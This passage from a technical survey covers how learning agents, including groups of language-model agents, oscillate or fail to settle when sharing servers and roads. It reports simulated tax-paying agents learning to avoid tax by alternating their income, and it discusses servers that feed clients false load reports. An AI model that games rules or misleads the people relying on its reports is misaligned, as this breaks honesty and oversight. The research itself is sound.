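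The experiments included a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only while the other pulls a lever. Pulling the lever loses 1 point, so neither agent has an incentive to do it without a reward from the other. LIO agents learned to give that reward and came close to the best possible combined score of 9. This result shows that the idea works in a very small game, where a single reward to one partner solves the problem.

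The AI Economist, by Zheng and colleagues, applied reinforcement learning to a whole tax system. It simulated economies of four or ten agents that gather resources, trade and build houses. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation then shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner can see trades but not how skilled an agent is. Its reward is either the product of equality and productivity or a measure of welfare that gives more weight to agents with low incomes.

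Changing the taxes changes every agent's reward, so training the agents and the planner at the same time was unstable. Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents with low penalties for labour and no taxes, because early mistakes could otherwise reduce rewards so much that the agents stopped working. They then introduced random tax rates. The agents could see the rates, so they learned to respond to many different schedules before the planner began to optimise. When the planner later changed a rate, the agents already had a reasonable response, which reduced the need to wait for them to adapt.

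In a simple economy with one decision per agent, the planner found nearly the same taxes as an established formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In one of the larger simulations, with four agents, it outperformed the formula by 8% on welfare and 12% on the trade-off between equality and productivity. The Saez formula does not account for trade between agents or changes over time, so the comparison favours a planner trained in that simulation.

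The agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income. This works when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 10 units of income and 20% above that. An agent that earns 10 in each of two years pays 10 in tax, while one that earns 20 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 7. The planner kept its gains despite this behaviour because it trained against agents that were doing it, which a formula based on fixed habits would not have accounted for.

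A follow-up on pandemic policy, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), called itself a proof of concept and advised against using its learned policies in practice. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) trained a designer to steer agents in the stag hunt. In a version played on a small grid, the designer saw only the agents' recent moves but still got them to hunt the stag. Without steering, they hunted hares. Learned designers can exploit what they know about the particular kinds of learner they trained with, but they offer no guarantee comparable to the steering theorems, which cover any agent whose regret is low enough.

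### Retraining on data that the last update changed

Many designers update a system by collecting fresh data, fitting a new model and deploying it. If the agents react to the model, each deployment changes the data for the next one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this loop in *Performative Prediction*. At each step, the designer chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on the data that θₜ produced

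Retraining comes to rest at a stable point, where the model is already the best fit to the data that it produces. They proved that it converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1

ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The smoothness β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The result also requires the slope to change smoothly with the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so if this ratio is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning the distance keeps shrinking.

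Suppose an operator posts a forecast of the load on server 1, and agents avoid the server when the forecast is high. The operator then uses the load that it observes as the next forecast. With squared error as the loss, β/γ is 1, so the ratio is simply the number of jobs that leave when the forecast rises by one. Starting from a forecast of 60, two different reactions give:

- Load = 75 − 0.5 × forecast: 60, 45, 52.5, 48.8, 50.6, …
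- Load = 110 − 1.2 × forecast: 60, 38, 64.4, 32.7, 70.7, …

Both sequences have an equilibrium at 50. The first approaches it because each error is half the size of the one before. In the second, each error is 1.2 times the size of the one before, so the errors grow until the load swings between 0 and 100.

Smaller updates can help. If the operator in the second case moves the forecast only halfway to the observed load, the forecast goes from 60 to 49 and then to 50.1. But smaller updates would not help if a high forecast attracted agents and each extra unit in the forecast brought in 1.2 more jobs. The observed load would then be on the same side of 50 as the forecast but further away, so even small updates would move the forecast away from 50.

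A stable point can also be bad for the system. If the load were 60 − 0.5 × forecast, retraining would settle on an accurate forecast of 40, with 40 jobs on server 1 and 60 on server 2. A forecast of 20 would be wrong, but it would produce an even split and a better G. Retraining would move the forecast away from 20, because it optimises the fit to the data and does not account for how the forecast affects the agents.

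*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several designers, each retraining its own model on data that everyone's models influence. Each designer has a ratio like εβ/γ, but ε now measures how strongly its data respond to all the models together, and a similar curvature measure for the whole game replaces γ. Retraining converges if the squares of these ratios add up to less than 1.

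This can fail even when every designer would be safe alone. Suppose two companies forecast the load on server 1, and the agents react to both:

Load = 110 − 0.6 × first forecast − 0.6 × second forecast

If one company keeps its forecast at 50, the other's errors shrink by 40% with each update. If both start at 60 and retrain, their forecasts diverge as in the sequence above (60, 38, 64.4 and so on). The squared ratios are 0.72 each and add up to 1.44, so the condition fails. Neither company could discover this divergence by testing its own model while the other's stayed fixed.

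## When do delay and over-correction cause oscillation?

Corrections by the agents themselves can also be safe one at a time but too large together, like the two companies' forecasts.

When the servers are split 60/40, each agent on the busy one is right to switch, and a difference reward also favours the move (see section 2). But if all 60 switch in the same round, the load becomes 0/100, the worst possible split.

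They do better if each switches with some probability p. Ten agents need to leave and 60p leave on average, so p = 1/6 balances the expected load. At p = 1/3, about 20 leave and the split becomes 40/60, just as uneven as before. Above 1/3, the expected imbalance grows. Even with p = 1/6, the number that leave typically differs from ten by about three, so G averages −5,017, slightly better than the −5,050 from coin tosses.

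The right switching probability depends on the gap between the two loads. At 53/47 only three agents need to leave, but p = 1/6 moves about nine. Agents that always use 1/6 keep overshooting, and the load on server 1 ends up swinging between roughly 55 and 45. To settle, they have to lower p as the gap closes, so they need to know the size of the gap as well as which server is busier.

### Corrections that add up

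Suppose N agents see the same error e, and each corrects a fraction k of it. Together they remove Nke, which leaves

new error = (1 − Nk) × e

If N agents each correct a fraction k of the error, their collective gain is Nk. The error shrinks each round when the gain is between 0 and 2, although it also changes sign each round when the gain is above 1. When the gain is above 2, the error grows. For example, one agent that corrects 30% of the error leaves 70% of it in place. Ten such agents acting together have a collective gain of 3, so each round doubles the error and reverses its sign: 5, −10, 20, −40.

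Six of these agents would settle, because 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, but seven would not, because 1 − 2.1 = −1.1. A team that worked in tests with six agents could therefore fail when a seventh joined, even with no change to the program. Dividing k by the number of agents solves this, but in an open network that number may be unknown.

Old information lowers the limit. If the agents react to the error of d rounds ago, their collective gain has to stay below

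2 sin(π / (4d + 2))

The limit on the gain is 2 when information is current, 1 when it is one round old, 0.62 when it is two rounds old and 0.15 when it is ten rounds old. The agents in section 1 had a gain of one half and used counts one round old, so they overshot but still settled. A gain of 1 would have been ideal with current counts, but with counts one round old it would have made the load swing back and forth forever.

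### How much delay can the agents tolerate?

Programs on a network don't act in rounds. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman, of the Xerox PARC group, modelled them in 1989 as agents that review their choices at random moments. In the notation of Youssefmir and Huberman, who used the same model, it is

df/dt = α[ρ(f(t − τ)) − f(t)]

Here f is the share of agents on server 1. Each agent reviews its choice α times per unit of time on average, and each time it picks server 1 with probability ρ, which depends on the load a time τ earlier.

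Near balance, let x be the deviation of f from its balanced value. Each extra percentage point of agents on server 1 makes it β points less likely that a reviewing agent will pick it, so β measures how sharply agents react. The equation becomes

dx/dt = −α[x(t) + βx(t − τ)]

At the limit between settling and growing, the load swings forever with constant size, so x = cos(ωt) for some frequency ω. Substituting this and matching the cosine and sine terms on both sides gives two conditions:

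- 1 + β cos(ωτ) = 0
- ω = αβ sin(ωτ)

The first requires cos(ωτ) = −1/β. A cosine cannot go below −1, so no steady swing is possible if β is less than 1. If β equals 1, the second condition makes ω zero, which again rules out a swing. With β of at most 1, the system therefore settles however long the delay is. For larger values, the two conditions combine to give the point where oscillation starts:

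ατ = arccos(−1/β) / √(β² − 1)

The product ατ is the average number of times each agent reviews its choice during one delay. The limit is 1.21 reviews for β = 2 and 0.36 for β = 5. At the limit, a full oscillation takes three delays for β = 2 and about three and a half for β = 5. A much slower oscillation probably has another cause.

Accurate information makes β larger. In the PARC model, agents misjudge each server's payoff by a random error with standard deviation σ. For 100 jobs on two identical servers, β is about 56/σ, with σ measured in jobs, so reducing σ from 28 jobs to 11 raises β from 2 to 5. Agents with more precise but equally old readings react more sharply to small differences and therefore tolerate less delay. Blurring the readings would steady the system, but it could lead to a worse allocation of jobs if the servers differ. Youssefmir and Huberman note that as uncertainty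 grows, agents spread evenly over the resources even when an even spread is not the best one.

### From regular swings to chaos

Beyond the limit, the swings grow until nearly all the reviewing agents make the same choice, at which point the swings can't grow much further. In the two-server example, the load then moves back and forth between the servers in a regular cycle. Chaos, meaning irregular motion in which tiny differences soon lead to completely different loads, requires a more complicated response.

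With a very long delay, the load has time to reach ρ before new information arrives, so each new load equals ρ evaluated at the previous load. If ρ always falls as the load rises, the load can at worst end up alternating between two values. But in an example from Youssefmir and Huberman, one resource first improves as agents join and then gets worse. Its payoff is 4 + 7f − 5.333f², while the other's payoff is 7 minus three times its own share of the agents. ρ then rises and falls as the load on the first resource grows, so a light load and a heavy load can lead to the same next load. The steep parts of this curve magnify small differences in load, the hump folds the results back into the same range, and repeating this stretching and folding can produce chaos.

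For these payoffs and σ = 0.25, the balance point has about 70% of agents on the first resource, where β is about 3.4. By the formula above, oscillation starts at ατ = 0.57. In the example, α = 1 and the delays are at least 5, so ατ is at least 5, far beyond that limit, and the load is chaotic until the agents begin to vary their strategies.

### Agents that average with their neighbours

Agents that have to agree on something also have a delay limit. For instance, robots may match their speeds, or servers may compare loads and even them out. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004) studied networks in which each agent continually moves its value towards those of its neighbours. If every comparison uses values that are τ old, the agents converge only if

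τ < π / (2λ)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records who is linked to whom. Each pattern of disagreement has its own correction speed, and λ is the fastest. That pattern follows dx/dt = −λx(t − τ), which is the equation above without the term that acts immediately.

For 100 agents in a ring, with all links of strength 1, λ is 4 and the delay limit is 0.39 time units. If every agent compares itself with all the others, λ is 100 and the limit is 0.016. The extra links make agreement much faster when information is current, but they cut the tolerable delay by a factor of 25.

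### Routing on the ARPANET

Traffic on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, oscillated in everyday use. The network's nodes sent data along the path with the lowest total cost, and from 1979 the cost of a link was its measured delay, averaged over ten seconds. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes what could happen between two regions joined by two equal links, A and B. When most traffic used A, its queues grew and the nodes received a report of high delay. They all moved their traffic to B at almost the same moment, and after the next report they moved it back. One link was overloaded while the other was nearly idle, so about half the capacity was wasted.

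The oscillation didn't happen in light traffic, when most of a link's delay was the fixed time needed to send a packet along it. In heavy traffic the gain was very high. On a network of standard 56-kilobit lines, a busy line's reported cost could be 20 times that of a quiet one. Khanna and Zinky calculated that the average link would lose over 90% of its normal traffic if its reported cost reached that of four ordinary links.

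In July 1987 the network's engineers kept the routing algorithm but changed how it calculated costs:

- The cost of a standard land line stayed constant until the line was half full, and could never exceed three times its idle value.
- One update could change the cost by only a little more than half the idle value.
- Each new estimate of a link's load was averaged equally with the previous one.
- A link that came back into service started at its highest cost, so that traffic returned gradually.

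On a link whose normal traffic filled 75% of its capacity, the old routing metric would have driven away over 90% of that traffic and the new one less than 30%. Peak-hour round-trip delay fell from 635 milliseconds in May 1987 to 339 in August, although traffic grew by 13%. The comparison is not controlled, because the August traffic also had 18% shorter routes to travel on average. Khanna and Zinky still credit most of the improvement to steadier routing and better load-sharing. The number of packets lost to congestion also dropped sharply.

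The engineers gave up the guarantee that light traffic would take the fastest path. Smaller oscillations could continue, and the new link metric could not split one very large flow between two links.

Simulations of future air-traffic management have also produced the PARC model's oscillations, so the problem is not limited to computer networks.

### Smoothing and staggering

The averaging in the ARPANET revision is a simple filter that makes agents react to a smoothed error. This filter can steady even the ten agents that each correct 30%. If they act on the average of the newest error and the previous smoothed value, which starts at zero, a sudden error of 10 becomes −5, −5, 2.5, 2.5, −1.25, and so on, instead of doubling in size every round. *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments* (Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues, 2004) adds an exponential filter of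 this type to the PARC model and reports a stable response.

But smoothing also makes the agents slower to detect a real change. If the newest error counts for 10% of the smoothed value, the swings take about 13 rounds to halve instead of two. According to Khanna and Zinky, averaging made the oscillations on the ARPANET slower, while the cap on each change limited their size.

Staggering agents so that they don't all act at once works very well when their information is current. Ten agents leave the busy server one at a time, and the eleventh sees an even split and stays. Staggering helps less when information is delayed. The agents in the PARC model already act at scattered moments, and they still oscillate, because everyone who acts during the delay reacts to the same outdated reading. Reviewing less often helps. When β is 5, each agent should wait nearly three times as long as the delay,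 on average, between reviews, so it also responds more slowly when a server fails.

Staggering updates can also conflict with other parts of a design. ARPANET packets carried only their destination, so the nodes along the way had to agree on the route. If some nodes had updated later than others, packets could have travelled in loops. Khanna and Zinky ruled out staggering because it would have required extensive changes to how the network forwarded packets.

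### Paying for variety

Under Hogg and Huberman's reward mechanism (see section 1), one agent might read the load from 5 time units ago and another the load from 20 time units ago. Each agent occasionally reconsiders and chooses a strategy with probability equal to that strategy's share of the total payoff. Which strategies earn most depends on what the other agents are doing.

In Youssefmir and Huberman's example, the available delays range from 5 to 45, and 99% of agents start with the shortest. The system is unstable when nearly all agents use the newest information. The oscillations die away as agents spread over the 100 strategies, because some agents then react to the latest peak in the load while others react to an earlier trough, and their corrections partly cancel. *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* also calculates the minimum variety the population needs for this to work.

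When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents instead of solving the equations for average behaviour, sudden bursts of oscillation interrupted the stability. Many different mixes of strategies can keep the load steady, so nothing holds the population at a particular one. Agents keep switching strategies for small gains, and the mix drifts at random and occasionally becomes unstable. The rewards then restore a stable mix, usually a different one. If agents reconsider their strategies more often, the system recovers faster but bursts are more frequent.

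The mechanism also requires agents to adopt these strategies. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, object that different people own the agents in an open system, so no designer can tell them all how to choose. They propose changing the servers' behaviour instead.

### Misinformation and refusals

In *Efficiency through disinformation*, Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam (2003) analysed two servers that each process one request per unit of time. Clients send each request to the server with the shorter queue, but the queue lengths they see are τ time units old. As a result, the difference between the queues swings up to 2τ in each direction and repeats every 4τ. With a delay of 5, one queue is at times ten requests longer than the other, and the pattern repeats every 20 time units. The number of clients matters only when the swings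 are large enough to empty a queue. With 20 clients and a delay of 20, each server is idle part of the time and the pair loses a quarter of its capacity.

If each client has a probability p of receiving a false answer about which queue is shorter, the swings shrink to 1 − 2p times their original size, so false answers one time in four halve them. However, false answers also make the queues vary more at random, which can outweigh the benefit if the original swings were small. At p = 1/2, the answers contain no information about which queue is shorter.

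False answers also make it harder for the clients to adapt. If 20% of clients always use server 1, the others can't compensate when p exceeds 0.375. If one server is twice as fast as the other, it should get two thirds of the requests, so p has to stay below one third.

Klein and colleagues tested a version in which servers refuse requests at random, more often when busy, and the client then tries the other server. They simulated 20 clients and two servers, with 100 runs per setting. A long delay raised the average completion time from 160 to 167 units. Refusals brought it back to 161, but the servers refused 35% of requests, which the clients had to send again. In a second scenario, a server offered places of declining quality, like seats in a cinema. The long delay cut average quality from 9.6 to 7.6. Refusals restored it to 9.6, but the servers refused 66% of requests and completed about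 9% fewer requests.

To avoid unnecessary refusals, each server can check its recent load for a regular rhythm and start refusing requests only when it finds one. A rise and fall in total demand could trigger refusals by mistake, but it affects both servers at the same time, whereas delay makes one busy while the other is quiet. The servers can therefore compare their loads to tell the two apart. In the first scenario, selective refusal eliminated unnecessary refusals when there was no delay and worked as well as constant refusal when there was.

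Neither paper considers whether servers should mislead their clients. Clients may need accurate reports for other reasons, such as deciding whether to buy more capacity. Clients that discover the reports are unreliable may ignore them or gather their own data, and the damping could disappear. Allowing servers to misreport also gives their owners an excuse to do so for profit. Klein and colleagues warn that self-interested providers may not describe their load accurately.

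A server can also damp the swings without deceit. Metzler and colleagues show that refusing a fixed fraction r of requests has the same effect as giving false answers with probability p = r/(1 + r). A server that openly refuses one request in three at random therefore halves the swings, as false answers one time in four would. The remaining objections are the extra traffic and the delay for clients whose requests are refused.

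### Language-model agents on shared servers and roads

Copies of one language model given the same prompt are likely to make the same choice, so their collective gain can be very high. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna one job each and a choice of two servers, one that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two. In one condition, the agents saw how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the last round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents went to the larger server, the ten it rejected all went to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all went back to the larger one. Without these counts, most rejected agents tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

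The same team tested 50 copies of a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, as commuters on two identical roads. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, set the travel time at 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and close to 100 if nearly all took one road. Every agent knew its own recent roads and travel times, and most also received a daily message:

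| Daily message | Travel time (minutes) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly every agent changed road each day |
| Yesterday's time on both roads | 71 | Oscillation, partly damped |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 | Close to an even split |
| Less crowded road and both times | 80 | Oscillation |
| Less crowded road and a warning that others may switch to it | 95 | About 96% stayed on one road |

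Choosing roads by coin toss would have averaged 60.8 minutes, better than any of these results. In one run without messages, a 29/21 split became 2/48 the next day, so an error of 4 agents from an even split became an error of 23 in the opposite direction. Adding travel times to the tip made the result worse, as the PARC model would predict if the figures made the agents react more sharply. The warning stopped the oscillation but left the agents stuck in a bad split. At 47/3, an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but hardly any did, apparently because each expected the others to move.

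Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, the average was 71 minutes when all received only the travel times, 95 when all received the warning, and 65 when five received the warning and the others received only the times. The warned agents avoided the emptier road while the rest favoured it too strongly, so their errors partly cancelled. This is a simple form of Hogg and Huberman's remedy, although the designer has to find the right proportion to warn.

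These results don't apply to every population. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed near an even split whether they were given the travel times or the warning. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents responded to the warning in the same direction as the GPT agents but didn't lock onto one road. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites another experiment, in which language-model travellers converged on equal travel times over 20 days.

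A small difference between prompts can be enough to spread the agents out. In another part of the server study, nine agents had one round left and two servers to choose from, one able to take six jobs and the other two. The agents learned that the larger server, which had been out of service, was working again. Four of the five models tested sent nearly every request there and completed about six jobs of a possible eight. If each agent chose independently with the best probability, the group would complete 7.4 on average. Ezaki and colleagues then put a random number in each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. When each agent had a different number, GPT-6.1 Sol went from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.25, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 5.0 to 7.25. When all the agents in a group had the same number, Sol completed only 5.1, because nearly all the agents in some groups moved to the smaller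 server. Claude Haiku 5.5 sent every request to the larger server regardless of the numbers.

Asking the models to randomise is not a reliable substitute. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), groups whose members had the same identifier did worse than groups with private identifiers, even when the prompt told the agents to choose at random. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran groups of three or four agents that shared one or two units of capacity. Smaller models overloaded the system in 54% of rounds and larger ones in 73%. Well-tuned coin tosses would overload it in 26% to 31%. Mori and Johnson caution that model size was not the only difference between the runs. They suggest leaving the reasoning to the language model and the random choice to ordinary software.

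The designer can't calculate the gain from the servers' capacities alone, because it also depends on how the agents receive the information. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle could step forwards or backwards after reading the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. With strong links between agents, Claude agents did the reverse. Changing the model or report format could therefore invalidate the result of a stability test, which makes such a system difficult to certify (see section 10).

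Variety among agents may not prevent overloads when capacity is scarce. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents based on very small language models compete for between one and six units of capacity. A mixed population that learned from its rewards almost never overloaded the system when capacity was ample, but it caused more overloads than a population of identical agents when there was room for fewer than about half the agents. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should all run the same cheap software. However, the identical agents in this comparison were calculated coin tosses rather than language models, with the probability set to the capacity divided by the number of agents. The result supports well-tuned random choice when capacity is scarce, but gives no reason to expect that identical language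 models would do as well.

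## Do learning agents settle when feedback is prompt and accurate?

The oscillations in section 6 came from old information and from corrections that were too large when combined. Even when agents have current information and correct in small steps, they can fail to settle if their interests conflict.

Matching pennies is the standard example. Two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the second agent usually shows heads, the first learns to show heads too. The second then switches to tails to do better, and the first has to follow, so each agent's improvement undoes the other's. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time, at random.

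Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. A designer may create such a game deliberately, for instance by rewarding one agent for finding faults in another's work. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) mentions another case, in which language models learn from human preferences by playing a zero-sum game against themselves.

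### Spiralling away from equilibrium

Let x be the first agent's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let y be the same for the second agent. The first agent's average payoff is then xy, the second's is −xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose each agent knows the other's current probabilities exactly. Both move at the same time, taking a step of size η in the direction that improves their own payoff:

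- new x = x + ηy
- new y = y − ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the terms in xy and leaves

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the agents circle the equilibrium about every 63 steps, and their distance from it doubles about every 139 steps. Reducing η to 0.01 slows the doubling to about every 13,900 steps, but no step size brings the agents closer to equilibrium. Eventually they reach the limits of −1 and 1. An agent at a limit shows the same side every time until the other's response makes it switch.

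If the agents take turns, so that the second sees the first one's new probabilities before it moves, the distance stops growing, but they keep circling.

### Other learning rules also cycle

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of methods called follow the regularised leader. An agent adds up what each action would have earned so far, then chooses the probabilities that give the highest expected total after subtracting a penalty that discourages it from putting everything on one action. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights, a standard method that uses repeated multiplication to raise the probability of actions with good results and lower the rest.

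They proved that in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. First, a measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant, so the agents neither reach it nor drift ever farther away. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares this measure to the energy of a physical system. Second, if many copies of the system start from slightly different states, the region they occupy keeps the same volume when measured in accumulated rewards. The region therefore cannot shrink to a point, and because it also stays within bounds, almost all paths must return close to where they started.

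The result holds even if the agents use different penalties, and it extends to networks of agents that play zero-sum games with their neighbours. But it assumes infinitely small steps. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents taking steps of a fixed size move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in a class of games that includes matching pennies.

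Low regret therefore doesn't show that agents are settling. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied agents whose average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, faster than the usual 1/√t, but which still cycle forever.

### Why averages can mislead

When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average behaviour over time converges to a Nash equilibrium, even if their actual behaviour keeps circling it. Researchers call convergence of the actual behaviour "last-iterate convergence", and this is what matters in a running system.

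Suppose all 100 jobs go to server 1 in odd rounds and to server 2 in even rounds. Each server's average load is 50, as it would be at equilibrium, but G is −10,000 in every round. More generally, if server 1's share of the jobs averages one half and has variance V, the average score is

−5,000 × (1 + 4V)

An operator who looks only at average loads would miss the second term.

The average is useful when learning is only a way to compute a strategy. For example, a poker program can practise against itself before release, and its designer can then deploy the average of its strategies instead of the last one.

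### Fast learners on two servers

Agents can also fail to settle when a stable, even split would suit them all. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) analysed multiplicative weights on two roads, which work the same way as the two servers. In each round, every agent learns the exact load on both servers. It multiplies its probability of using each server by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that server's load, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to one. The learning rate ε stays fixed.

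They treat the agents as a continuous crowd, so the share on server 1 equals the probability x of choosing it. For N agents and two equal servers,

new x = x / [x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − ½))], with a = 2N ln(1/(1 − ε))

The agents settle at an even split if a is at most 8. Above 8, nearly every starting point leads to a permanent alternation between two uneven splits. For 100 agents, the limit corresponds to a learning rate of about 3.9%. Starting from 60 jobs on server 1, two different rates give:

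- ε = 3%: 60, 44.9, 52.6, 48.6, 50.7, …
- ε = 10%: 60, 15.4, 99.6, 0.8, 99.6, …

The agents are over-correcting again. Near an even split, the collective gain is a/4, and the agents start to oscillate when it passes 2, as in section 6. With 1,000 agents, the highest safe rate falls to 0.4%. If the servers differ in speed, a large enough population behaves chaotically instead of alternating. Even then, the average load on each server converges exactly to its equilibrium value.

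The number of agents matters here because waiting times grow with it. If the designer divides each wait by the number of agents before the agents learn from it, the two equal servers are stable at any rate up to 98%, however many agents there are. As in section 6, this requires knowing the number of agents.

In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017), Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras had already found cycles with only two agents and two servers. They scaled costs to lie between 0 and 1, so the cycle required an extreme learning rate of 0.99995. They also found chaos when the servers were unequal.

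They also proved that a small change to the rule prevents both. If agents multiply each probability by (1 − ε × cost) instead of (1 − ε) to the power of the cost, they converge to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game, where the cost of using something depends on how many agents use it. Each agent must start with some probability on every action but can have its own learning rate. However, the multiplier must stay positive, which limits ε to less than 1% when a server can hold 100 jobs. That is well below the 3.9% at which the original rule becomes unstable, so part of the improvement comes from slower learning.

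### When every agent is rewarded with the system score

Agents are most likely to settle when each receives either G or an exact difference reward. Any change by one agent then alters its reward by exactly as much as it alters G (see section 2). Game theorists call such a system a potential game, with G as its potential. The hints in section 3 use the word "potential" in a different sense.

Suppose the agents move one at a time, and only when the move increases their own reward. Every move then raises G, so the system can never return to an earlier joint action. The number of joint actions is finite, so the moves must end at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by moving alone. In the server example, even agents that all start on one server need only 50 moves to balance the load. In other systems, the number of joint actions can be enormous, so the argument gives no useful limit on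 the number of moves.

The final equilibrium can be poor. In section 5's example of two communication protocols, the score G is the agents' combined reward. If both agents use the old protocol, they stay with it and G remains at 1, although switching together would raise it to 2. A difference reward doesn't help, because it also measures one change at a time.

Simultaneous moves remove the guarantee, because moves that would each raise G alone can cancel out when agents make them together (see section 6). Small changes in probability interfere much less than whole moves do. If every agent adjusts its probabilities in the direction that would raise expected G alone, and the steps are small enough, the combined change also raises expected G.

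The argument also fails if the rewards are only approximately aligned with G, as when credit is estimated or agents have interests of their own. Such rewards may contain a conflict like the one in matching pennies. Lazarsfeld and colleagues study harmonic games, which consist entirely of this kind of conflict. In a harmonic game, the amounts that agents would gain or lose by changing only their own actions always add up to zero, after suitable weighting. In matching pennies, for example, the loser of a round would have gained two points by showing the other side, and the winner would have lost two. Every game with a finite number of actions is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game, apart from payments that don't affect anyone's choices. The harmonic part can keep the agents circling even if most of the reward comes from the potential part.

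### No learning rule works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no learning rule in a large class, called uncoupled rules, is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium for every set of rewards. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's changes depend on its own rewards and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other agents' rewards. Most learning agents work this way, because they know only their own rewards.

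One of their proofs uses a game with three agents, each choosing between two actions. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. At the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability ½. The argument goes as follows:

1. A slight change to agent 3's payoffs would move agent 1's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.51, and leave the others at ½. This is because agent 1's probability has to make agent 3 indifferent between its two actions.
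2. A rule that always reaches equilibrium must therefore leave agent 1 at 0.51 in the altered game.
3. Agent 1's rule doesn't depend on agent 3's payoffs, so it must also leave agent 1 at 0.51 in the original game, where the right value is ½.
4. The same applies to the other two agents, so none of them corrects its own deviation. The growth rates of small deviations then add up to zero, which means they can't all be negative, as they would have to be for every deviation to die away at a steady rate.

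The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on the current state. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in which no agent randomises its actions, if one exists. They describe these methods as search procedures, so the agents may have to try many combinations of actions before reaching one.

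The 2003 theorem also does not exclude rules that work in particular kinds of games, including zero-sum games and two-player potential games. In these games, an agent can infer something about everyone else's payoffs from its own. Rewarding every agent with G creates this situation, since all the agents then have the same payoffs.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, removed the restriction to uncoupled rules. They found a game for two agents with three actions each in which no deterministic rule converges, even if it uses both agents' payoffs. Their definition of convergence has two requirements:

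- An agent never leaves a Nash equilibrium.
- Some continuous measure of progress falls at every step outside the equilibria and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

The equilibria of their game form a closed loop, like the rim of a disc. A rule could move every point of the disc straight up until it reaches the rim. But a point that starts just above the bottom of the rim would cross the whole disc to reach the top. Its progress measure would have to fall continually, yet start and finish at almost the same value. The proof shows that every other rule for this game leads to a similar contradiction.

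This second requirement is strong, and few games have such a loop because it depends on a coincidence of payoffs. Milionis and colleagues extended the result to approximate equilibria in a wider range of games, but only for rules that also stop at every approximate equilibrium. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), reported that the extension holds for errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. Neither result covers rules that involve chance.

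In games without such coincidences, agents can still converge by computing an equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it. That barely counts as learning, and the computation may be infeasible. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that if any rule always reached an equilibrium, however slowly, and each of its steps were quick to compute, then equilibria themselves would be quick to compute. Most computer scientists doubt that they are. Biggar et al. prove versions of the conjecture for two families of rules and show that the general version may be hard to settle.

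These theorems concern rules meant to work for every game, but a designer only needs a rule that suits one system. The theorems leave that easier problem open, especially if the designer can also choose the rewards.

### Optimistic updates

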